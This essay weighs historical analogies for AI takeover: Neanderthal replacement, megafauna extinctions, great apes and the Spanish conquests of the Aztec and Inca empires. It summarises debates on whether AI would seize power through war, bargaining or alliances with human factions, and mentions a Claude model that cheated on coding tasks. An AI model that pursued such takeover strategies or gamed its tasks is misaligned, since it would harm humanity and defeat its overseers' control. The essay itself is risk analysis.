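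Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that engineers get only one try, because they can test their methods only on AIs too weak to take over, but the methods must then work on an AI strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a long continuum between the two. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, yet it cannot conquer the world. They argue that AIs will pass through a similar middle stage, when people will be able to observe problems and correct them.

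In April 2024, Matthew Barnett argued in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* that once people have aligned an AI slightly smarter than themselves, it can help them align a still smarter one, and so on. Ryan Greenblatt objected that researchers had tried a similar chain, in which weaker models supervised stronger ones. He said this helped with chess puzzles but not with training ChatGPT's reward model, the component that scores its answers.

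People can shape AI, whereas the Neanderthals could not shape the newcomers who replaced them. How much protection this gives depends on how well training works, and the Neanderthals' fate is not evidence about that. Yudkowsky and Soares list bad behaviour by AI systems, such as a Claude model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, as evidence of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is "distinctly human, not alien". They may be right, but that would make the analogy closer, because the newcomers who replaced the Neanderthals were also human.

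AIs also don't compete with people for food. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, list three ways in which one species drives another extinct: it competes for the same resources, hunts its victims or changes their environment. They argue that none of these applies to current AI. People supply AI with its energy, chips and networks, so a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. They conclude that mutual dependence is more likely than competition.

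This protection lasts only as long as the dependence. Richards and colleagues concede that a superintelligence might decide to kill people as a drain on resources if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran without them. They think such an economy is a long way off, because robotics advances more slowly than software. But two groups can compete without sharing a diet. Data centres and power plants take up land, and both AIs and people need energy. Richards and colleagues also mention the plants of the Late Devonian, whose spread altered the atmosphere and may have helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species. The example shows, as they intend, that intelligence is not what decides extinctions, but it also shows that a species can destroy others without competing for their food.

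Another objection is that people fear AI because they imagine it with human drives. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", and the science writer Michael Shermer took up the point. On this view, evolution gave apes a drive to dominate, but nobody has to build one into a machine. Torres replies that a bulldozer with a jammed throttle can wreck a city without feeling anything. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible could harm people only because they were in the way.

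Pinker's point refutes the idea that an intelligent machine must want to rule. But an AI could still seek power without enjoying it, because almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more resources and freedom of action. The Neanderthal case doesn't depend much on a desire to dominate either, since modern humans in the competition models only had to feed themselves to outcompete the Neanderthals.

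Speed is the one difference that mostly makes AI look more dangerous. The Neanderthals disappeared over hundreds of generations. Torres calculates that a computer simulation of a human brain could do the work of a doctorate, which takes people more than eight years, in under five minutes, over 800,000 times as fast. Faster thinking doesn't speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete, so dividing a 7,000-year overlap between Neanderthals and modern humans by this factor, which gives about three days, doesn't predict how long an AI takeover would take. Still, a takeover could happen within one human lifetime. A slower takeover would give people more time to react, and unlike the Neanderthals, they have censuses, company accounts and written history that would show them what was happening.

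### Barnett's argument from trade

Barnett, who now works at Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI, uses the Neanderthals to argue the opposite case. In December 2023, in the discussion under his question *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, he imagined that scientists had brought the Neanderthals back and engineered them to be smarter and stronger than modern people. (EA is effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, and "x-risk" is existential risk.) In his scenario, the Neanderthals live in ordinary society and become numerous enough to win a war against everyone else. Even if their values were quite different, Barnett would doubt that they would wipe out humanity, and he would want a specific explanation of why they would. He thinks people should ask for the same explanation about AI.

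One reply was that the worry had been about takeover, not extinction. Another difficulty is that these Neanderthals grew up in human society and have human emotions, so readers may trust them for reasons that wouldn't apply to a machine.

Barnett has an answer to this second difficulty, because his argument does not depend on shared values. In April 2024, after Chris Leong (2024) posted *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a paper by Leonard Dung, Barnett wrote that economists usually model people, firms and countries as purely self-interested, yet these models don't predict constant war. War destroys things that both sides want, so a settlement is normally better for both. Misaligned AIs, he argued, would therefore do better to seek legal rights, take jobs and buy what they wanted. Dung answered that a unified agent with enough power and no concern for human welfare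 would probably still try to take control.

The model behind Barnett's argument is simple. Call everything in dispute 1, and let p be the AI side's chance of winning a war. War would cost the AIs a and humanity h. Fighting is then worth p − a to the AIs and 1 − p − h to humanity, so both sides prefer peace if the AIs' share lies

between p − a and p + h

If the AIs have a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake by fighting, then any settlement that gives the AIs between 60% and 80% is better for both sides than war. This range exists because war causes these losses, whatever either side values.

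There may be no deal that both sides would accept if they disagree about who would win a war. Wei Dai, who took part in the same discussion, gave an example in which AIs put their chance of victory at 99% and humans put their own at 50%. If a and h are the losses each side expects from war, the AIs would refuse anything below 0.99 − a, and humanity would refuse to give them more than 0.5 + h. They could agree only if their combined losses were at least 0.49, or nearly half of everything in dispute. Barnett accepted that a war could start this way, and even that the chance might exceed 10%, but not that war was the default. He pointed out that people are already irrational and most of them are not at war.

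Wei Dai thought the more likely problem was that humans would have no way to know that AIs would keep an agreement once the AIs grew stronger. This exchange partly inspired *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, in which the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AIs of roughly human-level power. He expects the two sides to disagree about their odds of winning, since AI capabilities are hard to measure, and he expects rapid improvements in AI to undermine any deal. He adds that human armies sometimes limit a war by sparing each other's cities or civilians, but AIs may have neither for humans to spare.

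Barnett maintains that the economic models hold even when one side is much more powerful. Goldstein excludes that case, because people who step on anthills have no need to bargain with ants. Suppose the AIs have a 99% chance of winning a war, and fighting it would lose them the equivalent of only 1% of everything at stake. A peaceful settlement could still be better for both sides, but the AIs would accept no less than 98%, leaving humanity with 2% at most. Barnett's argument is therefore still a reason to expect a settlement, but it doesn't ensure that people could live on their share.

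### Whether the same restraints existed in prehistory

Erich Grunewald used the Neanderthals to argue against Barnett on 25 July 2024, in the comments on Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). Barnett had just repeated his case there, with more emphasis on divided power. He wrote that an AI that attempted a violent takeover might fail and lose everything, and that other AIs would have their own reasons to resist it. If a war for world control broke out, he expected humans and AIs to fight on both sides.

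Grunewald replied that all of this was also true of modern humans and Neanderthals. Violence was dangerous for modern humans too. Neanderthals had every reason to fight back, and peaceful trade might have avoided the danger. No single person commanded the modern humans, who probably often fought each other. The Neanderthals still went extinct, in his view largely because of what modern humans did. He added that AIs might similarly compete with people for land and energy, and that their population might grow much faster than the human one. He said the analogy was neither perfect nor conclusive.

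Barnett's argument relies on lawful alternatives to violence, which did not exist 40,000 years ago. There were no courts, contracts or wages, so a band that wanted a valley could not buy it. Modern institutions might restrain AIs in a way that nothing restrained the first modern humans in Europe, provided those institutions stay strong enough to enforce their rules against AIs.

It is also unclear whether the Neanderthals are a counterexample to Barnett's claim that violence rarely benefits those who use it. Perhaps violence was rare for the reasons he gives, and the Neanderthals vanished because they were displaced in other ways. If so, Grunewald's reply doesn't refute Barnett's prediction of peace, but it does undermine the comfort people might take from it, because the disadvantages of violence don't protect a group that is being displaced without any fighting.

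Dividing power among AIs has a similar limit. Rivalry between bands of modern humans did not save the Neanderthals, and may have sent the losing bands looking for new territory. Rivalry among AIs would protect people only if at least one strong faction had a reason to defend them. Barnett expects many AIs to have a stake in the existing order. Wei Dai doubts that this would help people who consume much more than they produce, and compares them to landlords after a communist takeover.

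In his reply to Grunewald, Barnett agreed that AI is risky and that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one, although he thought the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent was rather weak. But he rejected the claim that a more intelligent population will by default come to pursue aims that lead to the other's extinction unless the two share the same values. He was right that one extinction cannot establish this.

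### A peaceful takeover

In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that Barnett's argument does little to reassure anyone who fears any takeover, violent or not. Barnett replied that a peaceful takeover would not be very bad, because if AIs gained nearly all the world's wealth fairly and lawfully, people might receive less than 1% of world income and still live well.

To explain why, he imagined robots that behave exactly like people and feel pleasure and pain as people do. He saw no more reason to object to such robots growing rich than to any other group growing rich. He admitted that a future in which AIs felt nothing could be close to worthless, but thought it unlikely.

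Cotton-Barratt agreed that such robots should be free to accumulate wealth, and thought that a world run largely by AIs could turn out well. But he worried that the AIs might later decide that the remaining humans used too many resources, reduce their rights by legitimate means, cull their numbers and keep a small population in "something resembling a nature reserve". Trade would not prevent this unless people still had something to sell. According to *AI rights for human safety*, the AIs' long-term interest in trade depends on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods. People have an absolute advantage in goods they produce more efficiently than AIs can, while a comparative advantage only requires them to be less far behind in those goods than in others. But a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee an income that covers food and housing, particularly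 if AIs are bidding for the same land and energy.

Barnett agrees with his opponents more than his optimism suggests. In 2023 he wrote that AIs would eventually be able to "defeat all of us combined", and that some benign form of AI takeover was very likely even if alignment succeeded. He disputes that the takeover would be violent, that humans would go extinct, and that losing control would be a disaster. The future he considers most likely could still count as an AI catastrophe, because humans might lose control permanently. Whether that would be bad is a moral question about what people owe to other minds, and the fate of the Neanderthals provides no evidence on it.

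## Large animals and apes after the spread of humans

Two cases, the Neanderthals and the Denisovans, are too few for a base rate. Large mammals provide many more cases. Modern humans reached one continent after another over tens of thousands of years, and palaeontologists know fairly well which large animals lived on each before people arrived and which remained afterwards.

### Losses by continent

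Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022) describes the losses among mammals heavier than 44 kilograms, about the weight of a sheep. The figures come mainly from the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky, who counted genera (groups of closely related species, such as the one that contains lions and tigers).

| Continent | Genera lost | Share | Arrival of modern humans (years ago) | Main extinctions (years ago) |
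|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 14 of 16 | 88% | 65,000–44,000 | 50,000–32,000 |
| South America | 50 of 60 | 83% | 16,000–8,000 | 12,000–8,000 |
| North America | 34 of 47 | 72% | 20,000–12,000 | 15,600–11,500 |
| Eurasia | 9 of 26 | 35% | 48,000–40,000 (Europe) | 48,000–23,000 and 14,000–10,000 |
| Africa | 10 of 48 | 21% | Humans evolved there | No single period |

Barnosky's count includes genera that vanished from one continent but survived elsewhere, such as horses, which died out in the Americas but not in Eurasia. Counting only the genera that died out everywhere lowers the share lost to 80% for South America, 60% for North America and about 15% for both Eurasia and Africa, while Australia's stays at 88%.

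The largest animals fared worst. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more were left by the year 1000. Very few mammals under 10 kilograms died out in the same period. Many surviving large animals became much rarer. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructed the past population sizes of 139 living species from their genomes and found that 91% had declined, the larger ones most steeply.

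### Hunting or climate

The climate was also changing while these animals disappeared, and researchers have argued for two centuries about whether climate or people killed them. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) analysed 360 papers published between 1959 and 2024. Of these, 82 blamed mainly humans, 82 mainly climate, and 71 a mixture. Most of the rest named no main cause. Opinion varied greatly by discipline. In ecology journals, 36% of papers blamed humans and 17% blamed climate, while in journals on the ice ages and their aftermath, 15% blamed humans and 31% blamed climate.

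The evidence is less evenly balanced than the opinions in published papers. Svenning and colleagues point out that elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million. They survived many climate swings as severe as the most recent ones, then vanished from both continents. Earlier climate changes that caused extinctions killed off trees and molluscs but did not hit large mammals especially hard.

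The dates are also hard to explain by climate. Australia lost most of its large animals more than 40,000 years ago, the Americas mostly within the last 20,000 years, Madagascar about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago. This sequence fits the spread of people but no single climatic event. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, the history of human settlement alone accounted for 64% of the variation in losses between regions, compared with 20% for the best model that used only climate.

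The evidence that humans drove large animals to extinction still has gaps. Archaeologists have found no sites in Australia or New Guinea where people killed these animals. Some Australian species have no direct dates, and mastodons left the American Arctic before people arrived. *Destructive by nature?* cites two recent modelling studies that examined the evidence in detail and reached opposite conclusions.

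*Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* estimates that the continent's large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after humans arrived. Hunting could still explain such a slow decline because, as the science magazine Nautilus notes, large mammals have long pregnancies and mature late. If hunting made deaths exceed births by just 0.1% of the population each year, a population of 100,000 would fall to ten in about 9,200 years. Over thirty years it would shrink by only 3%, too little for any hunter to notice.

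Humans were probably the main cause of large-animal extinctions on most continents, and almost certainly on the islands. The case for climate is strongest in northern Eurasia, where regional studies more often support it.

### High and low base rates

The losses since 1500 look very different. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, now counts 96 of about 6,150 mammal species as extinct since then. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found that 21 mammal genera had died out over the same period, all but four of which lived only on islands.

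| Group | Period | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Large-mammal genera in Australia | Last 50,000 years | 88% |
| Plant-eating land mammal species of a tonne or more | Late Quaternary, up to the year 1000 | 81% |
| Large-mammal genera in Africa | Last 50,000 years | 21% |
| All mammal species | Last 129,000 years | 5–6% |
| All mammal species | Since 1500 | 1.6% |
| All mammal genera | Since 1500 | 1.6% |
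| All plant and animal genera that the IUCN has assessed | Since 1500 | 0.45% |

The fourth row is based on the 351 extinct species counted in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*. Anyone who wants a base rate for how other species fare when one becomes dominant can therefore choose a figure from below 1% to nearly 90%. The choice matters because at least one forecaster revised an estimate of AI risk after studying rates like these.

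Part of the gap comes from the length of the period. If mammals kept losing 1.6% of their species every 500 years, about four-fifths would be gone after 50,000 years, though this calculation is not a forecast. Wiens and Saban found that extinctions of genera across all plants and animals peaked more than a century ago. In later work, described in the University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, they warned against projecting past losses forward. Invasive species on islands caused most of those losses, whereas the main threat today is habitat destruction. The outlook may be worse for mammal species. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* puts their current extinction rate at about 1,700 times the rate at the beginning of the Late Pleistocene, 129,000 years ago.

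### Gorillas, chimpanzees and orangutans

Gorillas, after which the gorilla problem is named, still exist, so they count as survivors in every row of the table. The numbers below are rough, and several come from surveys about a decade old.

| Great ape | Number in the wild | IUCN status |
|---|---|---|
| Western gorilla | Just over 300,000 | Critically endangered |
| Eastern gorilla | Under 10,000 | Critically endangered |
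| Chimpanzee | 170,000–300,000 | Endangered |
| Bornean orangutan | About 100,000 in 2012, probably fewer now | Critically endangered |
| Sumatran orangutan | About 14,000 | Critically endangered |
| Tapanuli orangutan | Fewer than 800 | Critically endangered |

Hunting and disease have killed many African apes, while orangutans have lost much of their forest to farms and plantations. But the mountain gorilla, a subspecies of the eastern gorilla, has grown in number from about 250 in the early 1980s to just over 1,000, largely because people guard its habitat and treat its injuries. Other large animals have also recovered. Svenning and colleagues report that European bison have increased more than 160-fold since the 1960s as people became more tolerant of them. The aurochs died out, but its domesticated descendants, cattle, are now widespread.

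The future of these animals all depends on human decisions, which an extinction rate does not measure. If permanently losing control of their future counts as a catastrophe, gorillas have already suffered one, and so have cattle, despite their large population. The share of large land mammals that depend on human decisions in this way is far higher than the share that humans have driven extinct.

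### Which group humans would belong to

People count as large animals by weight and breeding habits, since most adults weigh more than 44 kilograms and women usually bear one child at a time. But large animals were in danger for particular reasons, and their extinction rate applies to the case of AI only if each of those reasons also applies.

Large animals were worth hunting for their meat, which an AI would have no use for. Other predators have threatened animals of other sizes. Australia has lost at least 40 mammal species since European colonisation in 1788, and *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* attributes most of these losses to cats and foxes that settlers brought with them. It was written to rebut a 2025 article that found no compelling evidence that these predators were responsible. Artensterben's *2026* (2026), a summary of that year's changes to the Red List,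 adds that small and medium-sized animals of dry regions suffered most. Large size is therefore not dangerous in itself, but it was when the newcomers hunted large game.

Slow breeding is a more general weakness, because it makes any lasting rise in deaths or fall in births harder to recover from. A large population gives limited protection against a steady decline. At 1% a year, 100,000 animals would dwindle to ten in a little over 900 years. Eight billion people, 80,000 times as many, would take about 2,000 years. People have a more important advantage than their numbers, which is that they would notice the decline and could try to reverse it if they still had the power to do so.

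Competition for land is the best analogy for the risk from AI because it requires no hostility. Large animals suffer most from it, since each one needs a lot of space, and people likewise depend on large areas of farmland. People's adaptability might not save them; Svenning and colleagues note that many of the extinct animals ate a wide range of foods and lived in several climates.

Africa's lower losses suggest that familiarity also matters. Its animals had lived alongside hominins for millions of years, while Australia's had no such history when modern humans arrived. People are encountering AI gradually, so their position is somewhat more like that of Africa's animals. However, nobody knows exactly how African animals adapted, and they had far longer to do it.

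If AI became dominant and competed with people for land, the high rates for large animals would be a better guide than the 1.6% for all mammals, most of which are small and of little interest to hunters. Even then, neither 72% nor 88% is a probability of human extinction. The dozens of lost genera are not independent cases, because *Homo sapiens* was the newcomer every time. The rates also apply only after a newcomer has spread across a continent, so they can't be used to estimate whether AI will become dominant.

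### Intelligence, culture and cooperation

Applying these cases to AI also requires explaining why humans prevailed. In AI Impacts' version of the second species argument, humans are dominant "primarily" because of their superior cognitive abilities. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts this. Elephants are cleverer than moths but never came to dominate them, which refutes any general law that the cleverer species takes control. The example is weaker evidence about species that want the same things, since elephants have little to gain from ruling moths. Australia's cats are harder to reconcile with the argument, because they helped to exterminate other mammals without dominating anything, and people with far better brains have struggled to stop them.

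Grace's main objection is about culture. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the intelligence of everyone who lived between them, and from banks, the internet and other means of coordination. Within a single society, intelligence seems to matter much less. By Grace's very rough figures, Americans with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average intelligence.

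The extinctions of large animals partly support her view. Earlier hominins were also capable hunters of big game, but severe, widespread losses came only with the expansion of *Homo sapiens*. Svenning and colleagues attribute the difference to denser populations and cultural changes. They say the extinctions were drawn out because people became more numerous and better equipped over thousands of years. But differences between the brains of *Homo sapiens* and earlier hominins could also have contributed, and we can't tell how much from mammoth bones.

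The philosopher Vinding argues in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* that writers on AI confuse two meanings of "intelligence": cognitive ability, of the sort IQ tests measure, and the ability to achieve goals in general. He considers this confusion very misleading. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, he says, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. People could then improve their machines more quickly, but many engines already reach 15% to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so nobody could double their efficiency more than a couple of times.

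Vinding's complaint applies to the second species argument. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, it is almost true by definition that the most intelligent species will prevail, but nobody has shown that AI will be more intelligent than humanity in this sense. If it means cognitive ability, AI may well surpass people, but the claim that it would then gain control needs a separate argument. His point about engines is less persuasive, because a group can gain control by organising existing machines better or by building more of them.

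Grace accepts much of the usual reply that AIs can share knowledge and cooperate too. She thinks AIs will probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, which would put them in an even stronger position than a comparison of individual minds suggests. But some knowledge is harder for them to get, because people pick it up from habits, each other and the objects around them.

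She thinks the reply fails for a small number of AIs only somewhat smarter than people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. To outdo a society, AIs would need to be comparable to a society, which is much harder than beating the best human. But as many copies of an AI can run as there are computers to hold them, so AIs may reach that level before long.

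Access to power is a separate obstacle for AIs. What Bob can do depends on his rights, his income and whether anyone listens to him, and people could withhold all of these from AIs. Grace also expects moderately superhuman AIs to sell their work to everyone else rather than keep it to themselves, with the proceeds going to their owners. Humans would then share in whatever AIs discovered, whereas gorillas have never been able to share in human science. This difference is real, but it lasts only as long as AIs keep adding to a common stock of knowledge that people can understand and use. Grace allows that AIs might take power in the long run as they become more capable.

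## The Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. By August 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlan, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in the Andes with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. These conquests took a few years or decades, compared with thousands of years for the replacement of the Neanderthals, and the losers were organised states with armies and cities.

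The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) used these conquests in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to dispute a view he had heard from Katja Grace and others, that an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. On that view, an AI that started in a laboratory with little money would need almost godlike technology. Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors are a counterexample. They had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and fought one another along the way, and he considers their lead in technology and cunning moderate. He concludes that, in mildly favourable circumstances, a small AI could take over the world more easily than people suppose.

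Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. Kokotajlo had never heard of Afonso when he began writing. He guessed from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be similar cases, and found this one after about 20 minutes of searching. This was a fair test of whether the first two were flukes, though a search for successful conquerors misses those who failed.

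Most of the troop numbers below come from Kokotajlo's essay, which he based on Wikipedia articles. He later read three books by historians and reported that his original claims had held up.

### How the empires fell

Cortés marched inland, fighting some peoples and allying with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him in Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people, and Cortés took him hostage in his own palace. The expedition was illegal, so the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest Cortés. Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. Then the city rose against the Spaniards. They fled by night in the summer of 1520, with heavy losses, and took shelter in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs. Cortés and the Tlaxcalans launched a general uprising from there.

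For the final siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his army. He also had 13 brigantines, small warships that could carry men, horses and cannon (Fitch 2004, *Spaniards Besiege Tenochtitlan*). Native workers did much of the building. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats.

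In Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir in the 1520s, and two of the emperor's other sons fought a civil war over the throne. Pizarro arrived just as one of them, Atahualpa, had won. Pizarro met him under a promise of peace, ambushed his retinue and captured him. For months Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, later rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards did not complete their conquest until 1572.

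| | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
| Dates | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 | 1506–1513 |
| European force | About 500, later 1,000 | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local help | 80,000–200,000 warriors | Inca generals and puppet emperors | Allies from local conflicts |
| Epidemic | Smallpox, from 1520 | Before Pizarro arrived | None that mattered |
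| Gains | The empire | The empire | Strategic ports |

### Allies

Cortés fought the Aztecs with native allies, so the ratio of 500 men to several million people is misleading. The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native allies and disease did much of what legend credits to the Spaniards. A reader who cited Restall in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* pointed out that native Mexicans belonged to mutually hostile states, which sought partners against one another and tried to keep their strongest neighbours in check. The Tlaxcalans saw the Spaniards as useful recruits in a war against Tenochtitlan.

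Older accounts understate the role of the Spaniards' native allies because many rely on what the conquerors wrote. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that Spanish letters and memoirs presented the invasion as a just war and native people as childlike. Native sources show the allies more clearly. The American Historical Association's *Mexicas Defend Themselves Against the Spanish Catapult* includes an account by the Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan, in which the Tlaxcalans form up in rows while the Spaniards slowly lead the besiegers into position.

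Kokotajlo's essay already gave the allies a large role, and their importance supports his main claim that a takeover does not require overwhelming strength. But their importance also weakens any version of the argument in which a few hundred outsiders overpower millions, because Cortés would probably have lost without willing allies. Even before he reached Aztec territory, a single city-state could have destroyed his force if it had kept up its attack for several days.

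### Epidemics

In the sharpest criticism of the essay, Matthew Barnett wrote in the discussion beneath it that disease was the main cause of both conquests and that technology and strategy had relatively little to do with them. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox, measles and influenza, while Native Americans had none. Barnett cited estimates that about 40% of the Aztecs died, and that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. He thought a society that suffered the higher losses had practically ceased to exist, because its chain of command was gone and many survivors were blind, ill or starving.

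Kokotajlo replied that even a 90% population loss would not explain the result, because a society 10,000 times the size of the Spanish force would still be 1,000 times its size afterward. He also thought the loss at the time of the conquests was closer to half. The two disagree about whether a state that loses most of its people loses power in proportion or collapses.

In Mexico, the timing of the smallpox epidemic supports Kokotajlo. Smallpox apparently arrived with the force sent to arrest Cortés, and Kokotajlo points out that it spread only after Cortés had captured the emperor, won over the Tlaxcalans and fled the city. It also struck his allies, and the defenders of Tenochtitlan still fielded a huge army. In Peru, the timing supports Barnett, because the epidemic brought on the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo answers that civil wars are common, so an invader could often find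 one without an epidemic.

He proposed the Black Death as a test because it killed a comparable share of Europeans, and he expected to find that small bands of outsiders had not taken over European kingdoms as a result. He was right that most kingdoms survived, but the test is weaker than it looks because the same plague was killing Europe's neighbours, whereas the disease in Mexico and Peru largely spared the newcomers.

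Afonso's campaign is better evidence that small forces can win without an epidemic, but he took ports rather than empires, perhaps because he wanted only ports, or because no disease had weakened the states behind them. The British victory at Plassey in 1757 is a closer test of whether a small force can conquer a large state without an epidemic's help. Robert Clive of the East India Company, heavily outnumbered, persuaded the commander of the Bengali army to change sides, and the company soon gained the right to tax Bengal. Disunity was enough there, although the British already had about a century and a half of experience in India.

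Later epidemics made the losses in the Americas far worse. Barnett cites an estimate that Old World diseases killed 90% to 95% of the native population. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so such figures are very uncertain. A 90% fall spread evenly over a century would mean losing about 2.3% of the population each year. The same proportion of today's eight billion people would be 7.2 billion deaths.

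Barnett concluded that people who take this history seriously should worry about AIs engineering pandemics. That danger is real, but the conquest is poor evidence for it, since the Spaniards did not design smallpox or understand how it spread. An argument about engineered pandemics needs evidence about what AI can do in biology.

### The size of the Spanish advantage

Kokotajlo's argument also works only if the Spaniards' technological lead was moderate. But one reader in the discussion of the AI Impacts essay quoted a military historian who puts American armies thousands of years behind those of farming societies in Europe and Asia. The decisive technologies were mostly old ones, such as horses, metal weapons and disciplined formations. A Roman legion that crossed the Atlantic would have had many of the same advantages. According to Macmillan's *Visualizing History*, the Mexica fought with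 wooden clubs, spears and feather shields against steel swords and armour.

Kokotajlo answers that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that plenty died in battle. Steel and horses let a small force survive fights against far greater numbers but did not make it invincible. How moderate the Spanish lead looks also depends on whether one compares weapons or whole societies.

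Guns mattered less than popular accounts suggest, which affects the analogy Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they predict in the chapter "We'd Lose" that a superintelligence would attack with technology people did not know was possible, and they compare humanity's position to that of Aztecs facing guns. Johnson's *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (2026) quotes the book's description of a gun as an Aztec might have seen it, "a stick where they point it at you and you die".

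Yudkowsky told a longer version on the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, excerpted in *Foyle's Shortform*. In it, Aztecs on the coast see a ship bigger than any they could build. One thinks that it cannot hold many men and that their own warriors are strong. Another warns that people who can build such a ship may also have better weapons, perhaps even magic sticks that make a noise and kill.

The story overstates the importance of Spanish guns, which took about two minutes to reload. Most of the fighting was with swords. The Mexica account of the siege describes warriors who moved from side to side and never stood upright, probably to avoid Spanish fire, so they had learned to cope with a weapon they could not make. The Aztec in the story who counted the men on the ship was right that his people could beat them, but he did not foresee that the newcomers would return with tens of thousands of fighters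 from neighbouring peoples.

All this is compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a weaker side cannot list in advance every way it might lose, which applies to political surprises as well as weapons. But the Aztec case does not show that unknown technology alone is enough to defeat the weaker side. Yudkowsky's other example, in which soldiers from 1825 face a tank from 2025, illustrates that claim better, but it is hypothetical.

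Kokotajlo doubts that equipment fully explains the conquests. He thinks 500 local warriors would not have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his weapons, trained them and left. He attributes the difference to experience. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for decades, the Spaniards had conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done. Aztec and Inca rulers had never dealt with such invaders, so they misjudged what the Spaniards were willing to do.

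This explanation fits the kidnappings well, but it makes the conquests less useful as evidence that an AI could take over through superior intelligence, because there is no reason to think the Spaniards were cleverer than the people they conquered. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might give an AI the same benefits as experience, which is plausible but does not follow from the history. People today can also learn from the conquests by reading about Cortés. Japan's rulers in the 1850s faced Western powers with much better weapons, yet Japan kept its independence and modernised its army and economy.

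### Takeover through alliances

In his talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A would-be ruler does not have to defeat everyone at once, because each victory attracts allies for the next fight, and people join the side they expect others to join. A force can grow quickly this way. Starting from 500 people, it needs fewer than eight doublings to reach 100,000.

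This part of the case applies most directly to AI. Kokotajlo imagines a war between two groups of people, not between humans and robots. The group that relies on AI advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, with obedient humans to put down those who rebel. The AI would need only better software for drones, hacking, intelligence and persuasion, not new weapons. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to fear Tenochtitlan and side with the Spanish, and a government at war might likewise have good reasons to accept help from an AI it did not fully trust.

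*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same events. Cortés could easily have lost. He attacked with too few men partly because he wanted to conquer the Aztecs before another European did. An AI that feared rival AIs might also strike too early, and people might defeat it. They would then have clear evidence of the danger while they were still strong enough to act on it.

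The essay concedes that the Aztecs had no realistic chance in the long run against a determined European campaign, because European power in the Americas was growing. Defeating Cortés would have given them time, perhaps enough to acquire horses and steel and to learn how Spaniards fought. Later Inca armies, which were more used to cavalry, won some open battles. People who defeated a first AI could do more with the time because they could stop building such systems, whereas the Aztecs had no way to stop Spain from building ships.

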